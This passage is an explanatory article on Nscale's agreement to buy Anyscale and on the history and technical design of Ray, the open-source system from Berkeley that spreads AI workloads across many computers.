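# Anyscale and Ray: what Nscale agreed to buy in July 2026

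## What Nscale agreed to buy in July 2026

On 30 July 2026, Nscale announced an agreement to buy Anyscale, a San Francisco software company founded in 2019. Nscale is a London company that builds data centres and rents out the computers inside them for artificial intelligence (AI) work. Anyscale's founders had created Ray, a free software system that spreads one program over many computers, while they were at the University of California, Berkeley. Anyscale sells the Anyscale Platform, a paid, managed product that runs on Ray. The two companies gave no price when they announced the deal, but Bloomberg put it at about $1.65 billion.

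### The announced terms

Nscale (2026) and its lawyers, Latham & Watkins (2026), called the contract a "definitive agreement", the usual term for a binding takeover contract. A letter of intent, by contrast, usually leaves either side free to withdraw. Anyscale's entire staff, about 200 people in the United States, Europe and India, would join Nscale. Anyscale would keep its brand and serve its existing customers as before.

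Those customers would also keep their choice of cloud, meaning the provider whose computers they rent over the internet. Anyscale promised in a statement that after the deal closed, its product would "continue to run across all major cloud providers". Nscale made a similar promise and added that customers would "over time" get the option of running the software on Nscale's machines. The promise matters because Nscale has data centres to fill, which gives it an obvious reason to steer Anyscale's customers into them. Neither company said how long its promise would last. A press statement also gives customers weaker protection than a contract, so what existing customers can insist on depends on the terms they have already signed with Anyscale.

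Keerti Melkote was Anyscale's chief executive when the deal was signed and spoke for the company in the announcement. Ion Stoica, who co-founded Anyscale and the data-software company Databricks, will remain Anyscale's executive chairman after the deal closes, according to Money.ro's *Ați auzit de Anyscale* (2026).

Nscale expected to complete the purchase in the second half of 2026, subject to closing conditions and regulatory approvals. It did not name the regulators, but the law firms' staffing gives a faint indication of the legal issues involved. Fenwick, which has advised Anyscale since its formation, assigned antitrust lawyers and specialists in trade and national security. Latham & Watkins brought in regulatory lawyers in Washington and London and experts on export controls. A British company buying an American one would probably hire such lawyers even if it expected no trouble, so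 their involvement is poor evidence that approval would be hard to get.

### Where the $1.65 billion figure comes from

The reported price comes from a single unnamed source, although several outlets have published it. Bloomberg News, which broke the story, attributed the figure to "a person familiar with the matter", according to Reuters' *AI cloud provider Nscale to buy software startup Anyscale* (2026). Nscale declined to disclose the terms. The Next Web's *Nscale owns the power and the data centres* repeated the figure and credited it to Bloomberg.

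The figure may still be right, since large deals often reach the press this way and the person may well have seen the contract. But the July announcements do not say whether Nscale would pay in cash, its own shares or both, or whether part of the sum depends on Anyscale's engineers staying for a certain time. Payment in shares would make the value especially uncertain, because Nscale was a private company in July and its shares had no stock market price. The public evidence from July supports nothing more precise than Bloomberg's report of about $1.65 billion.

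### Whether the purchase has closed

Signing the agreement commits both sides to the deal, but ownership passes only at closing, after the parties have met the agreed conditions and received any required regulatory approval. Until then, Anyscale still belongs to its existing shareholders.

Nscale had only signed a contract to buy Anyscale when it titled its release "Nscale Acquires Anyscale". The Next Web's headline also described Nscale as already buying the software, although the article itself described an agreement to buy. The past tense in later coverage is therefore weak evidence that the deal has closed. On 12 August Philbert Shih, an analyst at Structure Research, wrote that Nscale "acquired" Anyscale, but Shih (2026), in *Nscale acquires Anyscale*, gave no closing date and may have been repeating the release's wording. An undated Fenwick page calls the acquisition "pending". Patience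 (2026), in *Nscale Acquires Anyscale*, an analyst's note from the day after the announcement, also says the staff will move only once the deal closes.

Nscale's plans to sell shares to the public might provide better evidence. To list shares in the United States, a company must first file a registration statement, usually a Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. Nscale filed its S-1 on 18 September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*). Its interim accounts stop at 30 June, a month before the Anyscale announcement, so they cannot include Anyscale's business.

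Nscale amended the prospectus on 12 November. *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026) reports that the new version has preliminary results for the nine months to 30 September. Those results could include some Anyscale revenue if the deal had closed by the end of September, but a company-wide total alone cannot confirm this.

Completion therefore remains unconfirmed. The latest dated account above, Shih's of 12 August, does not settle the matter. The purchase may have closed quietly, or it may be waiting on a regulator. The companies' timetable runs to 31 December, so a deal still open in early December would not be late.

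### Why AI work needs many computers

Anyscale's business exists because most serious AI jobs are too big for one machine. These jobs run mostly on graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images on a screen, which takes a huge number of small, independent calculations, so a GPU does thousands of calculations at once. This design also suits AI models. A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and training or using it consists mainly of multiplying and adding those numbers repeatedly.

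Memory is one reason a single GPU is not enough. A hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. Holding it would take ten GPUs with 200 gigabytes of memory each. Training needs more memory because the computer must also track how each parameter has been changing. A common method uses about 16 bytes per parameter in total, which raises the count to 80 GPUs before any training data is loaded.

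Time is the other reason, and usually the bigger one. A training run that keeps 10,000 GPUs busy for 60 days would take one GPU about 1,600 years, even if it had unlimited memory.

So AI companies use clusters, which are groups of computers connected by a fast network and used as if they were one machine. Each computer is called a node, and a node built for AI typically holds several GPUs. Software has to divide the job into parts, assign each part to a node, move data to where the next step needs it, and detect failures. If each of those 10,000 GPUs fails once in five years on average, the cluster loses five or six of them every day, and a program that stops at each failure will never finish.

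Training is also only one of the jobs. Developers must first prepare the data, which may mean sorting through billions of documents, images or video clips. Inference comes after training and means running the model to get answers from it. A popular service needs many copies of the model running at the same time.

Anyscale says that AI work of every kind has become harder to organise. One of its examples is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, gets a score for each attempt and adjusts its parameters to score better. One such job mixes three kinds of work. Some GPUs run the model to produce attempts. Other computers run the simulated setting for those attempts, such as a game or a software project. A further group of GPUs updates the parameters, then sends the new version back to the GPUs producing attempts. If one group falls behind, expensive chips in the others sit idle.

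Anyscale concludes from this that software can no longer take the hardware for granted. It says software must account for how the racks connect, which nodes have which chips, and what has just failed, so the people who write it should work with the people who build the data centre. Anyscale is justifying its own merger here, and its description of the engineering can be right even if the two sides don't need a common owner. It built its product while its customers were running it on other companies' machines.

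### Neoclouds, and Nscale among them

Big general cloud providers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent out nearly every computing service a business might want, from file storage to databases. A neocloud is a newer kind of company that mainly rents out GPUs for AI. Reuters names CoreWeave and Nebius as Nscale's competitors in this business.

Nscale has used its present name since May 2024. It was previously part of Arkon Energy, an Australian company, and The Next Web traces its origins to cryptocurrency mining. Its customers include Microsoft and Anthropic. According to ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* (2026), Nscale had about 50,000 AI chips in operation and seven active sites by the time of its latest prospectus. The previous version listed half as many chips.

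Josh Payne, Nscale's founder and chief executive, said in the announcement that "we build and own every layer ourselves", from the power supply to the software. That describes the campuses Nscale is planning and building better than the five data centres it was running in September 2026. *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that four of the five were colocation sites, which are buildings that Nscale shares with other organisations.

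A customer who rents bare GPUs from a neocloud still needs software to divide the work among them. Nscale already had some of its own, particularly for inference. Anyscale would add a product that also covers the other stages and that machine-learning engineers at other companies already use.

### What changes hands and what does not

Ray is open-source software, and its licence lets anyone read, run, change and share the code for free. It is hard to sell copies of software that anyone can download for nothing, so companies built around open-source projects usually charge for running it. A customer could set up Ray on its own cluster, keep it up to date and fix it when it fails at night, or it could pay Anyscale to take over much of that work.

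At closing, Nscale gets:

- Anyscale itself, including its brand
- the Anyscale Platform
- the team of about 200 people
- the business with existing customers, among them the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, the AI video company Runway and Bedrock Robotics, which automates construction machinery

Nscale does not get the Ray project, which has been hosted since 2025 by the PyTorch Foundation, a non-profit body for open-source AI software. The Next Web wrote that the project "is not for sale", and the terms the companies announced support this. Nscale said that Ray would stay open source under community governance and that Nscale would join the foundation.

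Anyscale's engineers work on both Ray and the paid product, and they become Nscale's employees at closing. Anyscale said that the combined team would "invest heavily" in maintaining and improving Ray's free code, and that engineers from Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Red Hat and Alibaba had contributed to it over the past year. The purchase affects Ray far more directly through the Anyscale engineers who work on it than through the rights to its code.

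The agreement did not immediately change anything for people who use Ray without paying Anyscale. A university laboratory running Ray on its own cluster on 29 July could still use it for free on 31 July, with the same code and no contract with either company.

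## How Ray and Anyscale grew out of research at Berkeley

Berkeley researchers first built Ray for their own experiments. In the mid-2010s, Robert Nishihara and Philipp Moritz were graduate students there, working on reinforcement learning algorithms that needed more processors than one machine had. Nishihara, Moritz and Stoica (2025) recalled in *Ray is Joining The PyTorch Foundation* that the students spent most of their time on the infrastructure for running experiments across a cluster.

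Before writing a new system, they tried building an add-on library for Apache Spark in about 2016. Spark, a popular open-source program for analysing large data sets, had been created by earlier students in the same lab. In *Ray* (2017), Moritz, Nishihara and colleagues gave three reasons for abandoning the library: Spark was too inflexible, it added too much delay to each small piece of work, and it had no long-lived workers that could keep their own data in memory.

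### Three kinds of work in one loop

The students' reinforcement learning had the same three parts as the jobs Anyscale describes today: simulating a setting such as a video game, running the model, and training it. They called the model a policy, a rule (usually a neural network) that turns the current state of the game into a move. Serving, a form of inference, meant running the policy to get each move.

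Most machine learning at the time was simpler to organise. In supervised learning, a model learns from examples labelled with the right answers, so engineers could train it on one system and later serve it on another. Reinforcement learning doesn't allow that separation, because the policy has to choose each simulated move and each round of training needs new games. Its tasks also vary widely in duration and hardware. Simulating a chess move takes a few milliseconds, while a realistic simulation for a self-driving car can take minutes. Training usually needs GPUs, but many simulators run well on CPUs, the cheaper general-purpose processors found in every computer.

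Good specialised systems existed, such as Horovod for training and Clipper for serving. Moritz and colleagues considered combining several of them, but judged that moving data between them would take too long. Other teams had mostly written a new system for each project. One of these, for an algorithm called evolution strategies, had several hundred lines of code just for passing work and data between machines.

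### Why Spark and MPI fitted badly

Spark divides a job into stages. Each stage applies the same operation to many chunks of data, and the next stage starts only when every chunk is finished. This works well for totaling a year of sales records, because the chunks are alike and take about the same time. Simulated games can take very different amounts of time. If 100 processors each run one simulation, and 99 finish in one second while the last takes ten, then 99 processors sit idle for nine seconds and the cluster does useful work for only 11% of its available time.

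The other problem was delay. Spark relied on a central scheduler, the part of the system that decides which node runs what, and Moritz and colleagues put the overhead of such schedulers at tens of milliseconds. That hardly matters for a one-minute job, but it is longer than a seven-millisecond simulation step.

Nishihara, Moritz and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Real-Time Machine Learning* by training a program to play an Atari game. Their workload alternated between running many simulations in parallel and computing the next moves on GPUs. The Spark version ran nine times slower than an ordinary program doing one thing at a time. Their own prototype ran seven times faster than the ordinary program, which made it 63 times faster than Spark.

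Spark's slowdown accounts for more of the 63-fold figure than the prototype's gain does. The test was generous to Spark in some ways. The work came in regular stages, which suits Spark, and where Spark could not spread the GPU calculations over several chips, the researchers counted its result as if it had done so perfectly. But they also wrote both versions themselves, used a single game with very short tasks, and published neither the raw times nor the hardware. The test is good evidence that Spark was poorly suited to tasks lasting milliseconds, but not that Ray would beat Spark at analysing sales records. Moritz and colleagues wrote that Ray was no substitute for Spark in general data processing.

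MPI, the Message Passing Interface, had almost the opposite faults. It is a long-established standard for scientific programs, such as weather models, in which many processors work in step and constantly exchange numbers. MPI is fast, but the programmer has to specify what each process sends, to which other process, and when. That is awkward when nobody can know in advance which simulation will finish first. The programmer also has to handle recovery from a failed machine.

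Moritz and colleagues compared Ray with an MPI program on simulations of a simple pendulum. On one processor, both ran about 22,000 simulation steps a second. On 256 processors, the MPI program ran 2.16 million steps a second, about 37% of what perfect scaling would have given, while Ray ran 4.03 million, about 71%. The MPI program was slower because it ran in three rounds and waited for every simulation to finish before starting the next round. The researchers chose that arrangement to imitate systems like Spark, and they acknowledged that an expert could avoid the waiting by writing more complicated MPI code. The difference therefore reflects time spent waiting more than any hard limit of MPI.

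In a second comparison, Ray needed fewer GPUs than MPI. MPI programs commonly run the same code in every process and give each process the same resources. The existing MPI version of proximal policy optimization, a widely used learning algorithm, needed one GPU for every eight CPUs, or 64 GPUs on a cluster of 512 CPUs. The Ray version never needed more than eight GPUs, because it could run the simulations on machines without them. Moritz and colleagues calculated that this cut the cost by a factor of 4.5.

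### The seven requirements of 2017

Nishihara and colleagues argued for a new system in May 2017, at a workshop on operating systems in Whistler, Canada. Their example was an imaginary robot in an unfamiliar place. The robot combines video and laser measurements into several possible models of its surroundings, then simulates millions of sequences of actions, exploring the promising ones further. It has to do all this in time to choose its next movement.

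They drew seven requirements from this example and their own experience. The unit of work in all seven is the task, which in Ray is one function call that any node can run.

1. **Low latency.** The time from submitting a task to getting its result should be a matter of milliseconds.
2. **High throughput.** The system should handle millions of tasks per second.
3. **Dynamic task creation.** A running program should be able to start new tasks depending on the results of earlier ones, or on how long they took.
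4. **Heterogeneous tasks.** Tasks may differ widely in how long they run and in what hardware they need.
5. **Arbitrary dependencies.** A task should be able to wait for exactly the results it needs, without waiting for a whole stage to finish.
6. **Transparent fault tolerance.** The system should recover from failures without special code from the programmer.
7. **Debugging and profiling.** Programmers need tools for finding errors and slow steps, especially since learning programs involve chance and may behave differently on each run.

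Moritz and colleagues based the throughput target on a hypothetical cluster of 200 nodes with 32 processor cores each. If each core finished a task every five milliseconds, or 200 a second, the cluster would need 1.28 million tasks a second to stay busy.

Nishihara and colleagues argued that the requirements were hard to meet together, though none was hard to meet alone. Two systems, CIEL and Dask, already allowed flexible task creation and dependencies. But both used a central scheduler, and handling tasks in batches to raise its throughput made each task wait longer. Open MPI, a popular version of MPI, offered low latency and high throughput but left fault tolerance to the programmer.

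The prototype met the latency target, at least for empty tasks. Creating a task took about 35 microseconds (millionths of a second). Submitting an empty task and getting its result took about 290 microseconds on the same node and one millisecond on a different node. The 2017 paper did not report measured throughput for comparison with the target of millions of tasks a second. The group first published a rate in that range in its fuller paper on Ray.

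### The labs behind the software

Berkeley's computer scientists have long organised large projects as temporary labs. Professors from several specialities share a space with their students for about five years, and then the lab closes. One of these, the AMPLab (for Algorithms, Machines and People), produced Spark and Mesos, a program for sharing a cluster among many users. It closed in November 2016, according to VentureBeat's *Amazon, Google, Huawei, and Microsoft sponsor UC Berkeley RISELab, AMPLab’s successor*. The RISELab opened in January 2017, again for five years, and Stoica was among the professors who moved there.

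The "RISE" in the new lab's name stood for real-time intelligent secure execution. The AMPLab had worked mostly on analysing stored data, where a program could take minutes or hours, according to a university statement quoted in BigDATAwire's *RISELab Takes Flight at UC Berkeley* (2017). The RISELab studied how to make decisions on live data. Spark and Ray differ in much the same way.

Eleven companies sponsored the RISELab at its launch: Amazon Web Services, Ant Financial, Capital One, Ericsson, GE Digital, Google, Huawei, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and VMware. In their 2017 paper, Nishihara and colleagues thanked the same eleven for gifts, and also thanked the National Science Foundation and the Department of Homeland Security for funding. So the US government and several large cloud companies both helped pay for the research that became Ray.

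Sponsorship also brought the researchers close to likely users. When Anyscale announced itself in 2019, it listed four companies using Ray (Amazon, Microsoft, Ant Financial and Intel), and all four had sponsored the lab. Ant was the first to rely on Ray for a major live service. Because these companies already knew the researchers, the list is weaker evidence of demand than it looks. The overlap may also mean that the lab model was working as intended. O'Reilly's *Building the next-generation big data analytics stack* praised the AMPLab for listening to industrial partners while still producing highly cited papers, though its author advised two companies founded by lab members.

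One of those two was Databricks, which Stoica co-founded in 2013 and led as its first chief executive. Databricks built its business by selling services to companies that used Spark, which the AMPLab had released as open source. Anyscale's founders later did the same with Ray, and they have said that the students who created Spark inspired them.

Anyscale did not grow as large as Databricks, the precedent for it. Databricks had 7,100 employees in July 2024, eleven years after its founding, according to Pasricha's *Databricks* (2025). Anyscale had about 200 when it agreed to the sale, seven years after it was founded.

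### Who founded Anyscale

Anyscale formed in 2019 and announced itself publicly on 17 December that year. Nishihara, its first chief executive, had studied mathematics at Harvard before starting a doctorate at Berkeley in machine learning and distributed systems, in which many computers work together. Moritz had studied physics at Würzburg and mathematics at Cambridge, according to The Org's directory page *Philipp Moritz*. The two share first authorship of the 2017 requirements paper and the fuller paper on Ray.

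Stoica had experience turning research into companies, having co-founded Databricks and Conviva, which analyses video streaming. He had also co-directed the AMPLab before leading the RISELab.

Accounts differ on whether Michael I. Jordan was a fourth founder. Jordan, a Berkeley professor of machine learning, supervised Nishihara's and Moritz's doctorates with Stoica. When it hired a new chief executive, Anyscale (2024) wrote that "the trio" of Nishihara, Moritz and Stoica had founded the company. But the company's launch announcement, *Founders of Open Source Project Ray Launch Anyscale with $20.6M in Funding* (Nishihara, 2019), said those three founded it "along with" Jordan. *Why We're Investing in Anyscale*, by the lead investors, Casado and Horowitz (2019), also counted four co-founders.

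The launch announcement is the better evidence, so Jordan was a co-founder. Anyscale published it at the time, in the first chief executive's name, and the investors had good reason to know whose company they were backing. The later wording may come from confusing the company's founders with Ray's creators, because the 2019 announcement called only the other three "Ray creators". That label is also a simplification, since the requirements paper has ten authors and the fuller paper eleven, with Jordan among them both times. The requirements paper also thanks another researcher, Richard Shin, for substantial work on the prototype.

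### A bet that took time to pay off

Casado and Horowitz made the commercial case for the company. The computing power behind the most ambitious AI projects had been doubling every 3.4 months, while the number of transistors on a chip had traditionally doubled about every 18 months. At those rates, computing power would grow roughly 11-fold in a year and transistor counts roughly 1.6-fold. Faster chips could not close that gap, so developers would have to use many more chips at once, and most did not know how.

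But few companies were running projects of that kind. In *Welcome Keerti*, the post in which he handed over as Anyscale's chief executive, Nishihara recalled that the most common question in the early years was whether anyone really needed more than one machine. The three founders conceded in 2025 that the first wave of excitement about reinforcement learning, over Atari games and simulated robots, had led to little practical use. By their account, demand arrived with ChatGPT, released in late 2022, and the large language models that followed. The researchers had correctly predicted in 2017 what kind of software large AI jobs would need, years before many companies needed it.

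### From Nishihara to Melkote

Keerti Melkote replaced Nishihara as chief executive on 31 July 2024. Melkote had founded Aruba Networks, a maker of wireless networking equipment, in 2001, took it public in 2007 and continued to run it after Hewlett Packard Enterprise bought it in 2015. Albergotti (2024), in *Anyscale, software provider for OpenAI and other major firms, hires new CEO*, reported that the sale price was $3 billion and that Anyscale had hired Melkote to increase its sales. He was a conventional choice for a company founded by researchers in a new market. Melkote was still chief executive two years later, when Anyscale agreed to join Nscale.

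Nishihara stayed to work with customers and help set the direction of the product. Two directories, The Org and Standout, list Moritz as chief technology officer, though both are weaker sources than a company announcement. Stoica is executive chairman of Anyscale and still a professor at Berkeley, and Pasricha listed him as executive chairman of Databricks as well in April 2025. Jordan appears in none of these accounts of Anyscale's management. Nscale's July announcement gave no future job titles for Melkote, Nishihara or Moritz.

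## How Ray runs one program on many machines

A Ray program is an ordinary program in Python, the language most AI developers use. The programmer marks the functions that may run on other computers. Each time the program calls one of them, Ray picks a node, moves the necessary data there and makes the result available to the rest of the program. The programmer doesn't have to name any machine, so the same code can run on a laptop or on a cluster of several hundred nodes.

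### One function call from start to finish

Suppose a program has to shrink a photo and then write a caption for it. The example below assumes the programmer has already loaded `photo` and written two normal functions, `resize` and `write_caption`.

```python
import ray
ray.init()

@ray.remote
def shrink(image):
    return resize(image)

@ray.remote
def caption(image):
    return write_caption(image)

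small_ref = shrink.remote(photo)
text_ref = caption.remote(small_ref)
print(ray.get(text_ref))
```

- `import ray` makes Ray available to the program, and `ray.init()` starts it or connects to a cluster that is already running.
- `@ray.remote` marks the function underneath as one that any node may run.
- `def shrink(image):` names the function, and `return resize(image)` sets what it gives back. Both are normal Python. The next three lines do the same for captions.
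- `small_ref = shrink.remote(photo)` requests the work and returns immediately, probably before any node has touched the photo. The program receives an object reference, which works like a ticket for a result that may not exist yet.
- `text_ref = caption.remote(small_ref)` passes that ticket to a second task. Ray waits until the small photo exists, then gives the photo itself to `caption`.
- `print(ray.get(text_ref))` waits for the caption and prints it.

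A common beginner's mistake is to write `ray.get` straight after every call. The program then waits for each result before requesting the next one, and a cluster of 100 nodes works no faster than a single node.

Ray's *Task Lifecycle*, which covers version 2.48, describes what happens when a program calls `shrink.remote(photo)`. Ray first converts the function into bytes and stores them where every node can fetch them. It does this once per function, however often the program calls it. Ray sends a small argument, such as a number, inside the request. It puts a large one, such as a photo, into the object store, an area of shared memory on each node, and sends a reference instead.

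Ray then waits until all the task's inputs exist before requesting a worker, a process that can run tasks, from the scheduler on one node. It usually sends the request to the program's own node or to a node that already holds much of the input data. That scheduler either lends a worker or directs Ray to another node, and Ray repeats the request until a node provides a worker. The program's own process then sends the task directly to that worker.

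When the function finishes, a small result goes straight back to the caller. The cutoff is 100 kilobytes, according to Ray's *Anti-pattern* page on returning references. A larger result stays in the object store on the worker's node, and the caller receives only a note that the result is ready. If `caption` runs on a different node, Ray first copies the small photo into that node's store. All the workers on a node can read the same copy from shared memory.

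### A thousand images

Now suppose the program has 1,000 photos and each takes two seconds to shrink on one processor core. That is 2,000 core-seconds of work. A computer with eight cores needs 250 seconds, and a cluster with 100 free cores needs 20. The programmer changes one line:

```python
refs = [shrink.remote(p) for p in photos]
```

This line creates a task for each photo in the list and collects 1,000 object references. Ray spreads the tasks over whatever cores are free.

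Real runs take longer, because Ray has to start workers and move the photos. Adding cores beyond 1,000 doesn't help, because every photo already has its own core and the job still takes two seconds. If some photos take much longer than others, the program can call `ray.wait`, which returns as soon as a chosen number of results are ready. The program can then start the next step on those results while the slow photos finish.

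### Actors keep a model in memory

A task keeps nothing in memory after it finishes. That works well for shrinking photos but can waste a lot of time when captioning them. Suppose the captioning model takes 30 seconds to load and 0.1 seconds to caption a photo. If each of 1,000 tasks loads the model, the job uses 1,000 × 30.1 = 30,100 worker-seconds, more than 99% of which is loading. Ten workers would need about 50 minutes.

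An actor avoids this because it is a long-lived worker that keeps its data between calls:

```python
@ray.remote(num_gpus=1)
class Captioner:
    def __init__(self):
        self.model = load_model()
    def caption(self, image):
        return self.model(image)

actors = [Captioner.remote() for _ in range(10)]
refs = [actors[i % 10].caption.remote(p)
        for i, p in enumerate(photos)]
```

The first line makes the class below it an actor and reserves one GPU for each copy. In Python, a class bundles data with functions that use it. `class Captioner:` names the class. The code under `def __init__(self):` runs once, when the actor starts, and loads the model into the actor's memory. `def caption(self, image):` defines a function that other parts of the program can call, and its `return` line runs the model already in memory. The `actors` line starts ten actors. The last two lines distribute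 the photos among them in turn.

Ten actors that each load the model once use 10 × 30 seconds for loading and 1,000 × 0.1 seconds for captions, or 400 worker-seconds in total, so the job finishes in 40 seconds. Using 100 actors would cut the time only to 31 seconds but take 3,100 worker-seconds, almost eight times as many, because each actor has to load the model.

Actors have two drawbacks. Each one normally handles its calls one at a time, so a few slow photos can hold up everything behind them while another actor sits idle. An actor also can't move to the node that holds its data. Moritz and colleagues measured the effect of location by running 1,000 tasks on two nodes. When Ray sent each task to the node that held its input, the delay stayed about the same regardless of input size. When Ray ignored location, as it has to for calls to an actor, inputs of 10 to 100 megabytes made the delay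 10 to 100 times longer.

The choice also affects how hard the program is to write. Yadav, Garland and colleagues (2025), in *On the Duality of Task and Actor Programming Models*, showed that a programmer can rewrite any task program as an actor program, and vice versa. Actors tend to be faster because they coordinate directly, without a general system tracking which result depends on which. But the programmer has to handle messages that may arrive in any order, and five kinds of message can have up to 120 orders. Ray supports both styles, so a program can use tasks for the photos and actors for the model.

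### The 2018 design

Moritz and colleagues posted their full account of Ray in December 2017 and revised it in 2018. Their design had a global scheduler and a local scheduler on every node. The local scheduler received the tasks created on its node and normally ran them there. It passed a task to the global scheduler only if its queue was too long or the node lacked something the task needed, such as a GPU. Local schedulers therefore made most of the scheduling decisions.

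The global scheduler considered the nodes with the right hardware and chose the one with the shortest estimated wait:

*estimated wait = (tasks in queue × average task time) + (size of missing inputs ÷ average transfer speed)*

Suppose a task needs a one-gigabyte file that is already on node A, where 20 tasks of 0.1 seconds each are waiting. The estimated wait at A is two seconds. Node B has five such tasks waiting but would have to copy the file at two gigabytes a second, so its estimated wait is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 second. The scheduler picks B, even though A has the file.

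Ray kept permanent records in the global control store (GCS), not in its schedulers or workers. This database held the location of every object and the history of how the program had made it. The researchers split the database into pieces called shards so that more machines could share the load, and kept copies of each shard. If a scheduler crashed, Ray could start a new one that read what it needed from the GCS.

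The GCS also let a program request results that didn't exist yet. If node 1 needed a result that node 2 was still computing, node 1 left a request in the GCS. Once node 2 had stored the result and recorded its location, the GCS notified node 1, which copied the result from node 2.

Ray recovered lost work from the same records. Suppose a node fails with the small version of photo 417 in its memory. The GCS still records that `shrink` made it from the original photo, so Ray runs that task again on another node. If the original is also lost and an earlier task produced it, Ray repeats that task first. This works only if repeating a task is harmless, since a task that charges a credit card, for example, might charge it twice.

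Actors were harder to recover because their data depended on all their earlier calls. Ray could replay every call in order, or start from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the actor's data, and replay only the later calls. In one test, Moritz and colleagues killed two of ten nodes, which destroyed 400 of the 2,000 actors. The other eight nodes rebuilt the lost actors in about 70 seconds. Ray had to repeat 500 calls with checkpoints and 10,000 without them.

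### What the 2018 experiments found

Moritz and colleagues ran all their experiments on rented Amazon machines. Besides the tests against MPI programs, they reported these results:

| Test | Hardware | Baseline | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running empty tasks | 100 nodes | None | 1.8 million tasks a second |
| Adding up 1 GB of numbers across nodes | 16 nodes | Open MPI 1.10 | Ray took about 1.2 seconds, half as long |
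| Training an image-recognition model | 4 GPUs per node | Horovod and TensorFlow | Ray matched Horovod and came within 10% of TensorFlow |
| Serving a model, 4 KB inputs | 1 machine | Clipper | Ray handled 6,200 inputs a second, Clipper 4,400 |
| Serving a model, 100 KB inputs | 1 machine | Clipper | Ray handled 6,900 inputs a second, Clipper 290 |
| Teaching a simulated humanoid to walk | Up to 8,192 cores | Best published time | Ray took 3.7 minutes, against 10 |

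The rate of 1.8 million tasks a second exceeds the group's target of 1.28 million. But the tasks were empty, so the test measured how fast Ray could hand out work. Real tasks that wait for one another's results would run more slowly.

The 24-fold lead over Clipper is the least useful comparison in the table. Clipper received its inputs through a web interface, even though the program sending them ran on the same machine, while Ray passed them through shared memory. Moritz and colleagues acknowledged that Clipper was meant to answer requests from outside and that Ray wasn't a replacement for it.

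The humanoid test is better evidence for the design. A system that other researchers had built specifically for this algorithm failed at 2,048 cores because one central process couldn't keep up with the incoming results. The Ray version arranged actors in a tree, and each actor combined the results from those below it before passing them on. Changing seven lines of code had been enough to get a basic parallel version running. Doubling the number of cores made the program only about 1.6 times faster on average.

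Fault recovery could also save money. Cloud providers rent out "spot" machines cheaply because they can take them back at short notice, and a program that survives losing a node can use them. Moritz and colleagues assumed that these machines cost a quarter of the normal price, so they multiplied their estimated saving on proximal policy optimization by four, from 4.5-fold to 18-fold. This leaves out the cost of repeating lost work.

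### Why Ray gave up its central records

In the 2018 design, Ray had to write to the central store before it could run a task. That added at least one trip across the network, which matters when a task takes a few milliseconds. Adding shards allowed more tasks per second but did not reduce the delay. It also made clearing memory harder, because Ray can delete an object only after checking that nothing in the cluster still holds a reference to it.

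Ray 0.7 tried a different fix, writing the records a little late and having each node keep renewing a claim on its tasks. This removed the delay, but other nodes could confirm that a task had failed only when its claim ran out.

In *Ownership*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2021) moved the records to the processes that used them. The process that calls a task owns the result, and it records where the task is running, where the result is, what holds references to the result and how to recreate it. In the photo example, the main program owns both `small_ref` and `text_ref`, so it can look up or change their records in its own memory without contacting a central store.

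The owner can also keep a worker that a scheduler has lent it. If the next task needs the same resources, the owner can often send it to that worker without going through the scheduler.

The ordinary processes that hold these records can fail. Wang and colleagues dealt with this through what they called fate sharing. Suppose the main program starts task A, which starts tasks B and C and owns their results. If A's worker fails, Ray also stops any task that depends on those results. The main program owns A's result, so it runs A again, and A starts B and C again. This repeats more work than necessary, but machines don't have to coordinate which one repairs what. If the main program fails, the whole job fails.

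Wang and colleagues compared the new design, ownership, with Ray 0.7 and with a version that wrote to a central store before each task. Ownership cut the average delay before a task started by a factor of 1.6. The central version with two shards stopped scaling at about 60 nodes, while ownership kept scaling to 100, the most they tested.

The improvement was clearest in the slowest requests. On four GPU machines sorting 2,300 images a second, the median request took 54 milliseconds under both the central version and ownership. The slowest requests took about a second under the central version, compared with 108 milliseconds under ownership.

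They also killed a worker halfway through a ten-second chain of tasks. With ownership, the chain finished within twice its normal time. Ray 0.7 took longer than restarting the chain would have taken. When nothing failed, Ray 0.7 was up to 1.18 times faster than ownership.

Three of the seven researchers worked at Anyscale, and most of the comparisons were with earlier versions of Ray. The tests therefore give good reasons for changing Ray's design but little evidence about rival systems. Ray was based on ownership from version 1.0. Wang and colleagues added that few users had adopted its automatic recovery of lost results, because many programs needed their own recovery rules. Users mainly valued its speed and reliable clearing of memory.

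### How scheduling works in 2026

The GCS, now called the "global control service", no longer takes part in every task. It tracks nodes and actors, stores function code and reserves placement groups, which are sets of resources that a program needs together. A training job might reserve all 72 GPUs in one rack so that they can exchange data quickly.

Any node can schedule ordinary tasks, so each keeps a list of the free resources on all the others. In *Scaling Ray for AI workloads to 10k node clusters*, on Anyscale's blog, Lu (2026) explained why this causes problems in very large clusters. Each change on one node goes to the GCS, which sends it to every other node. At 10,000 nodes, an update about a reservation could take around 200 seconds to reach the node that launches the actors, and until then that node couldn't place any actors in the reserved space. Even after the update arrived,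 the node's list was often out of date, so it sent actors to machines that were already full.

A safety measure made this worse. Every three seconds, Ray replaced its running estimates with the last report from each node. In a small cluster the reports were fresh, so this reset did no harm. In a large cluster that had just started, the last reports still listed every node as empty, so Ray kept trying to place new groups on full nodes until the reports caught up. Removing the reset from the GCS, where it served no purpose, cut the time to create placement groups on 10,000 nodes to seconds. With this and the other fixes, Lu measured a 303-fold improvement over the previous year's version.

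Actor startup improved less. On 2,000 nodes, the full process of reserving resources and launching actors became 6.5 times faster. Ray could also launch 40,000 actors on 10,000 nodes, which the older version could not do.

Anyscale's engineers now plan to reverse part of the original design. Most programs need only a few nodes to make scheduling decisions, so Lu's team is concentrating the decisions on those nodes, and the others would no longer need the full list. Central scheduling was too slow for the millisecond tasks of 2017, but for a training job that starts tens of thousands of actors at once and then runs for weeks, accurate information matters more than saving a few milliseconds. The team is also moving the management of most actors from the GCS to their owners, in line with the 2021 design.

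### Very small tasks

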